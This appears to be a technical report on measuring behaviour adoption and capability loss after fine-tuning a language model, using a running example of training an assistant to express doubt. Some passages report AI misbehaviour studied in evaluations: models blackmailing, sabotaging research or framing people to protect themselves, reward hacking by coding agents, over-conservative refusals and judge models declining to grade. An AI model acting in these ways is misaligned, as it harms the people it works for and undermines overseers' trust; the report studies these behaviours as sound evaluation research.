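# Measuring how fully a language model adopts a new behaviour and how much capability it loses

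## What counts as adoption and what counts as loss

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing from that distribution. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then train it again to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Later they often train it further to add a new behaviour, such as a rule or a habit. This extra training changes the same parameters that support everything the model could already do, so developers need to measure both how fully the model has adopted the new behaviour and what it now does worse.

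For years, the usual way to teach a model a behaviour was to train it on people's choices between responses. The methods in this report get their training signal from written principles, a second model acting as judge, or synthetic text, and collect no new human labels.

This report uses one example throughout. An assistant model answers questions reasonably well but sounds equally sure of every answer. Its developer writes a principle that responses should clearly express doubt when the evidence for an answer is thin. An AI judge applies the principle, and the developer trains the model on the judge's verdicts. We call the model before this training the reference model, π0, and the model after it the adapted model, π. The target behaviour is expressing doubt when evidence is thin.

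### Four ways to train it

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. The developer generates responses that already show the behaviour and trains the model to reproduce them token by token. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had a helpful assistant answer prompts meant to elicit harm, critique its own answer against a written principle, and rewrite it. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to preserve helpfulness. The closest real case to the running example uses no written principle. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, drew ten answers per question from an instruction-tuned model, measured how often the answers contradicted one another, and added a matching hedge to each, on a scale from "impossible" to "certain". They then trained the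 model on its own hedged answers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a similar method in which a stronger model writes the hedged sentences.

In preference optimisation, the model answers a prompt twice, the judge picks the answer that better follows the principle, and training makes that answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The best-known version is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) summarises DPO as directly maximising the margin between preferred and dispreferred responses. The adapted model also learns whatever the judge favours for a bad reason, so a later section covers correcting a judge's errors.

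Reinforcement learning replaces the pair with a score. The model writes a response, a reward function scores it, the update makes high-scoring responses more probable, and the model writes again. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, break the route from principle to trained model into five steps: create questions that bring out the trait, sample two responses to each, have a feedback model choose between them under the principle, train a preference model that turns those choices into a number for any response, and run reinforcement learning against that number. The number is a proxy reward, since it stands in for what the developer wants. Bao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle*, used a single principle about doing the best for humanity, and trained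 with the standard objective

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|x)\big)$$

where x is a prompt, y a response, r the reward, and β the weight of a penalty for drifting from the starting model. (The KL term gets its definition below.) These pipelines are not always free of human labels: Bai and colleagues took their harmlessness labels from a model but kept human ones for helpfulness.

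Small choices in the reward can change what the model learns. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) includes a template for scoring honesty from 1 to 5. A confident correct answer scores 5, an unsure correct answer 4, "I don't know" 3, an unsure wrong answer 2, and a confident wrong answer 1. Suppose the developer in the running example used these scores as the reward for a model with probability p of being right. Answering confidently would then score 1 + 4p on average, hedging 2 + 2p, and declining 3. All three are equal at p = 0.5. Below that point declining scores highest, above it answering confidently does, and hedging never beats both. The template also gives a 5 for precisely expressed uncertainty, which might make hedging worthwhile if the judge applied that clause generously. Without that clause, the reward would train the model not to hedge, even though the rubric was meant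 to reward hedging.

Of the four methods, fine-tuning on synthetic documents uses training data that least resembles the target behaviour. A generator writes encyclopedia entries, news reports and memos that describe the assistant as admitting when evidence is thin, and the model trains on them by ordinary next-token prediction, as it did on its original text. The documents don't have to include any questions followed by hedged answers. The method works only if training on many such descriptions leads the model to behave accordingly in conversation. This requires more generalisation than the other three methods do, so a developer should first check that the behaviour appears at all.

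### Three parts of adoption

The basic measure is the adoption rate, which is the share of responses that show the target behaviour on a set of prompts where the developer wants it. A model or classifier judges whether each response shows the behaviour. The same rate can describe quite different situations.

A model may show the new behaviour only on prompts like those used in training, or also on prompts that differ in subject, format or situation. For example, a model that learned to hedge about obscure films might not hedge about a drug interaction. Durability is whether the behaviour persists when a user demands a straight answer, when the original instruction is far back in a long conversation, or when someone trains the model again for another purpose.

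Eikema and colleagues give evidence on the first two. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model's hedges match the consistency of its answers; hedges unrelated to that consistency score 0.5. Training OLMo2 13B, an open model, on the factual question set PopQA raised its score from 0.52 to 0.78 on PopQA test questions. On two other question sets, the score rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and 0.77. The training transferred well, but only between similar tasks, since all three sets consist of factual questions with short answers. Prompting the original model to express uncertainty raised its PopQA score to 0.58, about a quarter of the gain from training. The experiments cover only question answering and don't test what the model does when a user pushes back.

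### Three kinds of loss

A regression is a fall, relative to the reference model, in a capability or a safety property. The most obvious regressions are in knowledge and skill. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on safety data and ran a broad set of tests before and after. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, fell from 73.5 to 72.0. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, fell from 64.3 to 57.3, so testing only on MMLU would have understated the loss.

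Default habits are the length, directness and tone of a model's answers when nobody specifies them. A change in these habits can make a model worse to use even if its knowledge stays intact. Bai and colleagues found that over-trained models put boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" into most responses to hostile prompts. In the uncertainty experiment, when asked who directed *Two of Us*, the adapted model answers that it is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director. Across PopQA, about 54% of its answers carry the hedge "impossible" or "almost impossible". These hedges may well reflect the model's uncertainty accurately, but they are odd replies to someone who wanted a name. The accuracy score did not capture this, because Eikema and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it. By that measure the model lost at most 3.6 percentage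 points, which suggests that it kept most of its knowledge but gives little information about how its default habits changed.

Training meant to improve safety can also make parts of it worse. When Sun and colleagues applied DPO to Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, its score on StrongReject, a test of refusing harmful requests, rose from 56.6 to 97.7, but its score on a stereotype test fell from 89.9 to 70.3. A single average safety score would have hidden that drop.

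The older name for the capability part of these losses is the alignment tax. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) raises the concern that alignment might reduce performance, but also reports an exception. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, small models did worse on Python problems, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) defines the tax as an additional cost of aligning a model, and warns that developers may not adopt a technique with a high tax. Sun and colleagues calculate it as the score on a general test suite before alignment minus the score after. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) uses "safety cost" for the overall loss of usefulness and notes that "safety tax" has referred specifically to lost reasoning ability.

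Training a model to adopt a new behaviour does not always reduce its capability. *CONGRAD* (2025) reports slight gains on two benchmarks after preference training on the model's own judgements. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023) reports lower scores on two, but its baseline is raw LLaMA-7B, which has no instruction training, so the drop combines the loss from becoming an assistant with the loss from the particular feedback. In the running example, the reference model is already an assistant, and only losses relative to that model count.

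### KL divergence

All these tests share a weakness: somebody had to think of each one beforehand. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids that by comparing the two models' probabilities directly. For a prompt x, both models assign a probability to every possible response y, and there are two ways to measure how far apart the distributions lie:

$$\text{reverse KL:}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right]$$

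$$\text{forward KL:}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}\right]$$

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the two models' distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. To estimate reverse KL, one samples responses from the adapted model, subtracts each response's log-probability under the reference model from its log-probability under the adapted model, and averages the differences over responses and prompts. To estimate forward KL, one samples from the reference model and reverses the subtraction.

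Reverse KL is large when the adapted model π writes things that the reference model π0 would hardly ever write, while forward KL is large when π has stopped writing things that π0 used to write. Suppose that, on thin-evidence prompts, π0 hedges 10% of the time and π 99% of the time, with no other difference between them. Reverse KL is then 2.2 nats and forward KL 3.8. If π always hedges, reverse KL rises only to 2.3, but forward KL becomes infinite because π gives no probability to the unhedged answers that made up 90% of π0's output. (A real model's probabilities never reach zero, so in practice forward KL would be very large.) Reinforcement learning usually penalises reverse KL, which is convenient because the training samples already come from π.

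Divergence figures can also be per response or per token. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the divergence adds up along the response. Ten nats over a 500-token response is 0.02 nats per token. The per-token average can make a concentrated change look tiny. In the example above, all 2.2 nats come from the point where the response either hedges or doesn't, but averaged over 500 tokens they are only about 0.004 nats per token.

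KL divergence is attractive because it needs only some prompts and access to both models' token probabilities, not a benchmark, answer key or judge. It can also be used as a penalty during training, which, as Fränken and colleagues point out, limits changes in the model's behaviour rather than its parameters. But a divergence measured on trivia questions cannot detect a change in how the model writes code. And the penalty in reinforcement learning usually measures divergence from the model at the start of that stage, which is not π0 if supervised fine-tuning came first.

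### Why one number will not do

A model that never changes has a KL divergence of zero and no regressions, but it has adopted nothing. If the new behaviour is hedging, a model that hedges every answer has an adoption rate of 100% but is useless. Bai and colleagues made the same point about an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know", which is harmless but useless.

KL divergence does not show whether a model changed in the right way. Suppose half the prompts have thin evidence and half have solid evidence, and the reference model π0 hedges on 10% of each. One adapted model hedges on 99% of the thin-evidence prompts, another hedges on 99% of the solid-evidence prompts, and each matches π0 on the other half. Both are 1.1 nats from π0 in reverse KL, although the first has learned to hedge when evidence is thin and the second has learned something close to the opposite. Plotting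 reward against KL divergence, as a later section does, adds a second measure, but the reward is only a proxy for the intended behaviour.

It helps to score the behaviour both where it is wanted and where it is unwanted. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) does this for models that learn to decline questions. The prudence score is the share of questions the adapted model declines among those that neither it nor the reference model answers correctly. The over-conservativeness score is the share it declines among those the reference model answered correctly. The honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness. Under this formula, a model scores 50% whether it never declines or always declines.

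The most honest version of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 75.9% for honesty, with prudence at 67.7% and over-conservativeness at 15.9%. On a second, unfamiliar question set, prudence fell only slightly, to 64.7%, but over-conservativeness rose to 24.4%, meaning the model withheld nearly a quarter of the answers it used to get right. Prudence alone, which measures adoption, would have made the result look like an almost unqualified success.

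Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, measured adoption and loss with a single score. At a confidence threshold τ, a correct answer scores 1 − τ, a mistake scores −τ, and abstaining scores 0, so answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds τ. They kept the answering model unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide which of its answers to release. On TriviaQA, the selector released more answers than a calibrated confidence filter (30.9% against 20.2%), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5% against 23.0%). On NQ-Open, a different set of questions, the selector also beat the filter but scored below a system that always abstains. A hedging or abstention rate is therefore hard to interpret without the scores of models that always hedge and never hedge.

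## Scoring how often a model shows the behaviour

The most direct score is the adoption rate, the share of sampled responses that a judge marks "yes" for showing the behaviour. It describes what users will see, but it doesn't measure how strongly each response shows the behaviour. For example, if the behaviour is expressing uncertainty, a single "perhaps" in the last line counts as much as an opening statement that the evidence is poor.

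A graded rubric measures how strongly each response shows the behaviour. The judge scores each response, say from 1 to 10, against written descriptions of the levels, and the developer reports the average or the share above a cutoff. If the behaviour is hedging, an average of 5.5 could come from a model that hedges mildly on every prompt or from one that hedges fully on half of them, so the distribution is worth reporting too. Grades are also noisy. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a benchmark of business-school cases, automated grades had a Spearman correlation of 0.54 with human ones, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation between them. Human graders agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with the automated grades.

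Another option is a trained classifier, a small model that learns to recognise the behaviour from labelled examples. The Open Character Training project used one to recognise its personas. A classifier takes little compute to run and gives the same response the same score every time. But it learns whatever separates its examples, which may not be the behaviour itself. If most of the hedged examples contain "I'm not certain", the classifier may rely on that phrase and miss a response that hedges by explaining that two sources disagree.

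Pair accuracy is how often the model gives a wanted response a higher probability than an unwanted one, measured on held-out pairs. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) use it as their measure of alignment in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*. It requires no sampling, and no judge once the pairs exist, but it can rise while the model's sampled behaviour stays the same.

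A model can learn to rank a hedged answer above an unhedged one without hedging more often. Suppose the reference model gives one hedged answer a log-probability of −42 and one unhedged answer −40, so it ranks the pair wrongly. After training, the figures are −43 and −45, so it ranks the pair correctly. But the hedged answer is now less probable than before, and both answers are far too improbable to turn up in a sample. How often the model hedges depends on the many other responses it could give. If the lost probability went to other unhedged answers, the model hedges no more often than it did before training.

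DPO can produce this result because its loss depends only on how the gap between the two log-probabilities changes relative to the reference model. Here the gap has moved by 4 nats in the wanted direction, so the loss falls (from 0.69 to 0.51 with β = 0.1). Kim and colleagues also show that part of this margin is proportional to the difference in length between the two responses, which matters for hedged answers because they tend to be longer.

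Pair accuracy can also miss a real change. If a model had only two possible responses to a prompt, and the probability of the hedged one rose from 10% to 45%, the pair would still count as wrong because the hedged response would still be less likely. Pair accuracy is a reasonable check that preference training has some effect, but it is a poor substitute for the adoption rate.

### How Bloom and Petri produce a score

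Writing enough test prompts by hand takes a long time, so developers increasingly have models write them. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from Anthropic that does this. The user supplies a description of a behaviour and, optionally, some example transcripts. One agent works out what the behaviour would look like in practice. A second writes scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation). A third runs the conversations, playing the user and making up the results of any tools. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main metric, the elicitation rate, is the share of transcripts scoring 7 or more.

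To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the human ones, the highest of the judge models they tried, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The 0.86 indicates good agreement, but with only 40 transcripts its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92, and the team had refined the judge's prompts using these two models' mistakes. Rank correlation also can't detect a constant offset, so a judge that scored every transcript two points too high could correlate perfectly with the human labels and still put too many transcripts past the cutoff of 7. Somewhat reassuringly, Gupta and colleagues found that Opus and the human labels agreed best at the two ends of the scale.

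Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an older tool for exploring a model's behaviour broadly. A person writes short instructions for a scenario, an auditor model conducts the conversation and can rewind to try another approach, and a judge scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user. Anthropic's agreement figure for Petri measures a judge's consistency with itself. Two scorings of the same transcript typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Anthropic also warns that the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, since many scenarios aren't designed to bring out a given behaviour. Anthropic has since merged Bloom into Petri and handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, dates the handover to May 2026. In the merged version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a model writes both the scenarios and the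 1–10 rubric from the description of the behaviour.

Anthropic designed both tools mainly to find bad behaviour, which affects what their scores mean when a developer measures a wanted one. The agent running a Bloom conversation tries to bring the behaviour out and can stop once it succeeds. An elicitation rate therefore measures how often a persistent questioner can get the model to hedge, which may be much more often than it hedges for an ordinary user. Bloom's option of fixed, single-turn prompts gives a result closer to an adoption rate. Gupta and colleagues also caution that Bloom is less suited to checking objective correctness. A judge can detect that a response hedges but may be unable to tell whether the evidence is thin, so the developer should sort the prompts by strength of evidence beforehand.

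The scores also depend heavily on the auditor. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to test coding agents for reward hacking, meaning unintended workarounds on impossible tasks. Giving the auditor transcripts of the target model on a related benchmark raised the average score from 1.7 to 6.1 for one pairing of auditor and target. Giving it only the benchmark's abstract produced most of the same increase. For another pairing, giving the auditor a real codebase lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. The target model stayed the same in each comparison. A developer comparing π with π0 should therefore keep the auditor, its instructions and the judge identical, and should publish the configuration along with the rate.

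### The reference model's rate and the sampling settings

Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten models given odd traits through a system prompt, comparing each with the same model without the prompt. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for every trait except self-promotion. The team read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. A developer who had trained a model to promote itself, and measured it only after training, would have mistaken existing behaviour for an effect of the training.

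Results should include both the adapted model's adoption rate and the reference model's rate on the same prompts, because an adoption rate of 80% is a large increase if the reference model scored 10% but a small one if it scored 75%. Kim and colleagues make a similar comparison for pair accuracy by subtracting the reference model's score from the adapted model's.

The same experiment shows how much a system prompt can change a model's behaviour, since the altered and ordinary models had identical parameters. If the test's system prompt includes an instruction to be careful with uncertain claims, the score reflects both the training and that instruction. It makes sense to test both models with the system prompt planned for deployment, and again with none.

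Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 1 the model samples from its own probabilities, lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens, and at 0 it always picks the likeliest. Suppose a single token decides whether a response hedges, and training raises the probability of the hedging token from 40% to 60%. The same training then raises the measured rate of hedging from 40% to 60% at temperature 1, from 31% to 69% at temperature 0.5, and from 0% to 100% at temperature 0. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) runs each target model at its default sampling settings, which is sensible if users will get those settings too.

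With only one response per prompt, a rate of 50% could mean that the model always hedges on half the prompts or that it hedges half the time on all of them. When Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario five times, scenarios with very high or very low average scores gave stable results, while those in the middle varied a lot. Repeating prompts shows which ones are unstable, but it doesn't make up for having few prompts. With 100 independent prompts, one response each and a rate near 50%, the 95% interval is about ten percentage points either way.

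### Correcting for judge errors

A judge makes two kinds of mistake: it misses some responses that show the behaviour and flags some that don't. Let θ be the true rate, TPR the true-positive rate (the share of responses with the behaviour that the judge flags) and FPR the false-positive rate (the share without it that the judge flags anyway). The observed rate is then

$$p=\theta\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\theta)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}$$

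and solving for θ gives

$$\theta=\frac{p-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges. Suppose the judge flags 80% of the adapted model's responses, with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 10%. The corrected rate is (0.80 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or about 82%. The correction is small because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel. In 1,000 responses, the judge misses about 41 real hedges and wrongly flags about 18 other responses.

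The judge's errors no longer cancel when the rate is low, as it is for the reference model. If the same judge flags 20% of that model's responses, the corrected rate is about 12%, so the gain from training is 71 points rather than the observed 60.

The error rates must be estimated from human-labelled responses. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a model to decide whether pairs of review comments made similar points, estimated them from 164 labelled pairs. The model correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs, a TPR of 87%, but with so few cases the standard error is about four points. To include this uncertainty in the result, the study repeatedly resampled both the papers and the error rates and recalculated the correction each time. In the hedging example, if the judge had graded 500 responses and the error rates came from 100 labelled responses of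 each kind, the interval around 82% would run from about 76% to 88%, a margin of about six points either way, whereas the correction moved the estimate by only two points.

The denominator, TPR − FPR, is called Youden's J. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula assumes J is above zero, meaning that the judge beats random guessing. The formula divides any error in the numerator by J, so a weak judge, whose J is close to zero, makes the corrected rate very unstable.

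A more serious problem is that a judge's error rates can differ between the two models being compared. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts showed it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with a single set of error rates widened the false deficit to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

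Fiedler got better results from an estimator called PPI++, which uses labelled responses from each model separately. It starts from the rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's rate on all the responses and its rate on the labelled ones. When the judge is poor, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. In the biology case, PPI++ estimated the gap at about 15 points, which was in the right direction but too large. To measure adoption, a developer should therefore label some responses from both π and π0, and report the judge's error rates on each.

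### When the judge that trained the model also grades it

Training without new human labels is likely to make the judge's error rates differ between the reference model and the adapted one. Suppose the judge accepts any response containing "may" as an expression of doubt. Training against this judge makes "may" more common, including in answers that state their main claim flatly, which the judge then wrongly counts as adoption. If the judge's false positive rate is 10% on the reference model but 40% on the adapted one, an observed adoption rate of 80% corresponds to a true rate of 73%, whereas correcting it with the reference model's false positive rate would give 82%.

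The obvious remedy is to grade with a judge from another model family. This also guards against judges favouring models from their own family. Anthropic found slight evidence of such bias when GPT-5, used as a Petri judge, rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other judges did but was closer to those judges on the remaining models. A judge from another family can still make the same mistakes as the first, since developers train their models on much of the same text. It may also refuse to grade. Slater and colleagues replaced their first judge, Claude Sonnet 5, because it refused so often, and used a panel of three models from families not otherwise in the experiment. Agreement among the three was moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Claude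 Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of 893 audit transcripts, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined 9. Opus's refusals mostly involved weapons and cyber content, so dropping the ungraded transcripts would have removed some of the most sensitive cases.

A few hundred human labels, used only for evaluation, avoid the circularity more convincingly, and the judge-error correction requires them anyway. But human annotators also disagree with each other. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) had 247 annotators check an automated scorer for persuasion, deception and coercion. They matched its yes-or-no answers 75% of the time, while two annotators reading the same transcript matched each other only 68% of the time. When both annotators agreed, they matched the scorer 91% of the time across all the questions, though the cases they agreed on were presumably easier. If one hurried annotator supplies each label, the corrected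 rate estimates how often such annotators would report the behaviour, including their mistakes. Having two people label each response and discuss their disagreements takes more work but gives a better standard.

The third remedy is to have someone who hasn't seen the training principle write the grading rubric. This helps when the principle's wording has a loophole that training exploited. Automated rubric-writing doesn't guarantee this separation, because a developer who pastes the training principle into Petri Bloom as the behaviour description will get a rubric derived from that principle. An independent rubric may also measure something slightly different. On one case in the business benchmark, human graders using different rubrics gave scores ranging from 0% to 100%. So if adoption is 80% under the training rubric and 60% under the new one, the model may have exploited the first rubric,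 or the two rubrics may define hedging differently. Reading the responses that the two rubrics score differently is usually the quickest way to tell which explanation is right.

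## Testing whether the behaviour appears beyond the training prompts

Even with a reliable judge, an adoption rate describes only the prompts used to measure it. To find out whether the behaviour appears elsewhere, developers test the model on held-out prompts, which it never saw in training. The table lists five kinds of held-out test, ordered roughly from most to least similar to the training prompts, for a model that learned in chat to express doubt about obscure films.

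| Held-out test | Example | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts of the same kind | More film questions from the same generator | The model did more than memorise its training responses | Whether it relies on something that all the generator's prompts share |
| Paraphrases | The same questions with slang, typos or extra context | The behaviour doesn't depend on the exact wording | Whether it depends on the subject |
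| New subjects | Drug interactions or medieval history | The behaviour isn't specific to films | Whether it appears outside question-and-answer chat |
| New formats | An agent that searches files and writes a report | The behaviour isn't specific to chat | Whether other people would define the behaviour the same way |
| Evaluations built by other people | A published test of calibrated answers | The behaviour meets a definition the developer didn't write | Situations that no test covers |

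The order is only approximate, because a published set of film questions may be closer to the training data than a tool-use test the developer wrote. Stating how each test differs from training is more informative. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind did this when it trained Gemini 3 Flash to show a list of good traits, using single-turn advice as training data. For each of its four held-out tests, the team listed the number of turns, whether the model used tools, and the main difference from training, such as an adversarial user or a threat to the model's autonomy.

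### How each test can mislead

Test prompts of the same kind as the training prompts are the easiest to get, because the developer can set aside part of the generated data. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, generated 2,500 documents that associate AI assistants with compassion for animals, and held out 300 of them. They generated all 2,500 from one template, filling its slots from lists of 50 institutions, 40 domains, 8 document types and 7 styles of reasoning. A model could do well on the held-out documents by learning the template's stock phrases. Near-duplicates cause a similar problem, so a developer should remove test prompts that closely match a training prompt.

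A paraphrased prompt calls for the same behaviour as the original, so if the adoption rate changes, the model is sensitive to the wording. Changing even one word can matter. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 on a scenario that tempts an AI to sabotage cancer research. The model behaved much better when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name. The researchers think that safety training had become attached to the Claude character, and that under another name the model partly reverted to what it had learned about AIs from its original training text.

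Testing on new subjects can make a behaviour seem more general than it is if the task stays the same. The hedging experiment by Eikema and colleagues, for example, used only short factual questions. A stricter test would be to have the model summarise disputed medical research, where it has to decide which sentences need a hedge.

Tests in new formats can produce false passes. Google DeepMind's synthetic data contained no tool calls, and training on it without mixing in ordinary chat data sometimes made Gemini worse at using tools. If a test offers a harmful action through a tool, a model that can't use the tool looks well behaved, and it may invent a reason for declining. Testers can catch this by including harmless tasks that need the same tools, and counting a refusal as good behaviour only if the model can complete those tasks.

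Evaluations built by outsiders are useful because a developer's own idea of the behaviour can shape both the training data and the test. Brazilek and Tidmarsh built their main test, a set of 26 questions on animal welfare, alongside their training experiments. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the training documents and graded the answers. The model trained on documents scored 77%, against 40% for one trained on question-and-answer pairs, but Gemini may have given higher scores to answers that repeated ideas it had put into the documents. The document-trained model was also trained on about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the gap doesn't show that documents are a better format than question-and-answer pairs.

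### An effect that faded with distance

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, measured the effects of one intervention at several distances from its training data. Midtraining is an extra training stage after pretraining and before the model learns to act as an assistant. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 synthetic documents about AIs that chose a well-behaved action. A second copy was trained on documents about AIs that misbehaved, and a third had no midtraining. All three then received the same reasoning training, which included no safety training.

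On multiple-choice questions that had been used as seeds for the documents, the copy trained on good examples scored highest and the copy trained on bad examples scored lowest, as expected. The differences were smaller on textbook questions. These two copies scored about the same on five of seven chat tests, and each scored higher on one of the other two. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the three copies' averages did not differ significantly. A developer who tested only on the multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the documents worked.

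On the chat tests, the copies trained on documents with good and bad examples both did at least as well as the copy that skipped document training, so training on stories about AI misbehaviour seemed to help however the stories ended. Without the bad-example copy, OpenAI might have attributed the gain to the good examples. A developer teaching a model to hedge could run a similar control by training a copy on the same questions with unhedged answers.

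### Training on the test scenario and training on advice

Kutasov and colleagues had better results on prompts very different from the training prompts. They studied agentic misalignment, in which a model working with tools does something harmful to protect itself or its goal. Their main score averages three tests of whether the model will blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 started with a misalignment rate of 22%.

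The team first trained on scenarios nearly identical to the tests. It kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which a judge had confirmed that the model resisted the temptation, but training on them reduced the misalignment rate only to 15%. A separate update from Google DeepMind also reports that filtering bad responses out of fine-tuning data often achieves little.

The team then generated new responses with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, and removed those instructions before training. The new responses took the same actions but more often explained the ethical reasons for them. Training on them cut the misalignment rate to about 3%, and increasing the data to about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%. Results were similar when the team trimmed every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the number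 of examples doesn't explain the difference.

Finally, the team trained on conversations unlike the tests. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around a safety rule for a good cause, and the assistant gives careful advice, using no tools and facing no threat. Training on three million tokens of this "difficult advice" matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of data that resembled the tests. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a much wider range of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice did best of those compared. Training on scenarios that resembled the tests had not improved results on this assessment.

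Most of the benefit of the advice data came from the quality of its responses, not from its difference from the tests. In the last step of producing that data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, worse than the 15% from the filtered near-test data. The difference from the tests matters mainly for interpreting the result. If a model trained on advice passes, it must have learned something that applies to both the advice and the tests, whereas a model trained on near-test scenarios may have learned only those scenarios.

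Two details weaken the result slightly. The generator of the advice data received a summary of the failure that worried the team, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests, so the data wasn't produced independently of the test. The researchers also compared many datasets on the three tests. A test used to choose between training datasets is no longer fully held out, because the winning dataset is chosen partly because it happens to suit that test. The broader assessment is therefore better evidence. A developer should keep at least one test unused until the final model is ready.

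The team also trained on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AIs that behave well. With a large set of these, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller experiment on the effect of format, the researchers added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to chat prompts for safety training, without changing the users' requests. The model improved faster on the three tests, even though the tools were useless for the task. This fits the team's explanation that the original failure occurred because Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chat without tools.

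### Whether the gains lasted through reinforcement learning

Developers usually run reinforcement learning after these stages, which could undo the gains. To check this, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only ordinary fine-tuning, and the other three had trained on constitution documents followed by different chat data. They then trained all four with reinforcement learning on prompts that target harmlessness. The versions that started out better aligned remained so throughout this training, as measured by the misalignment tests, the constitution tests and the automated assessment.

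This is encouraging, but the reinforcement learning rewarded much the same behaviour that the documents had taught, so the result doesn't show what happens when later training is about something else. OpenAI's midtraining experiment is closer to that case. Its later training covered mathematics, code and reasoning, and the effect mostly disappeared. In the animal-welfare experiment, the advantage of document training was gone after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. The experiments differ in their models, documents and amounts of data, so we can't tell whether the kind of later training caused the different results. A developer should still rerun the held-out tests after the last stage of training, whatever that stage is.

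### What a perfect score leaves open

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of cases. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of generalisation, because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios like the test. Later models didn't get that training, but Anthropic published the blackmail scenario in 2025, so their pretraining text may include discussions of it.

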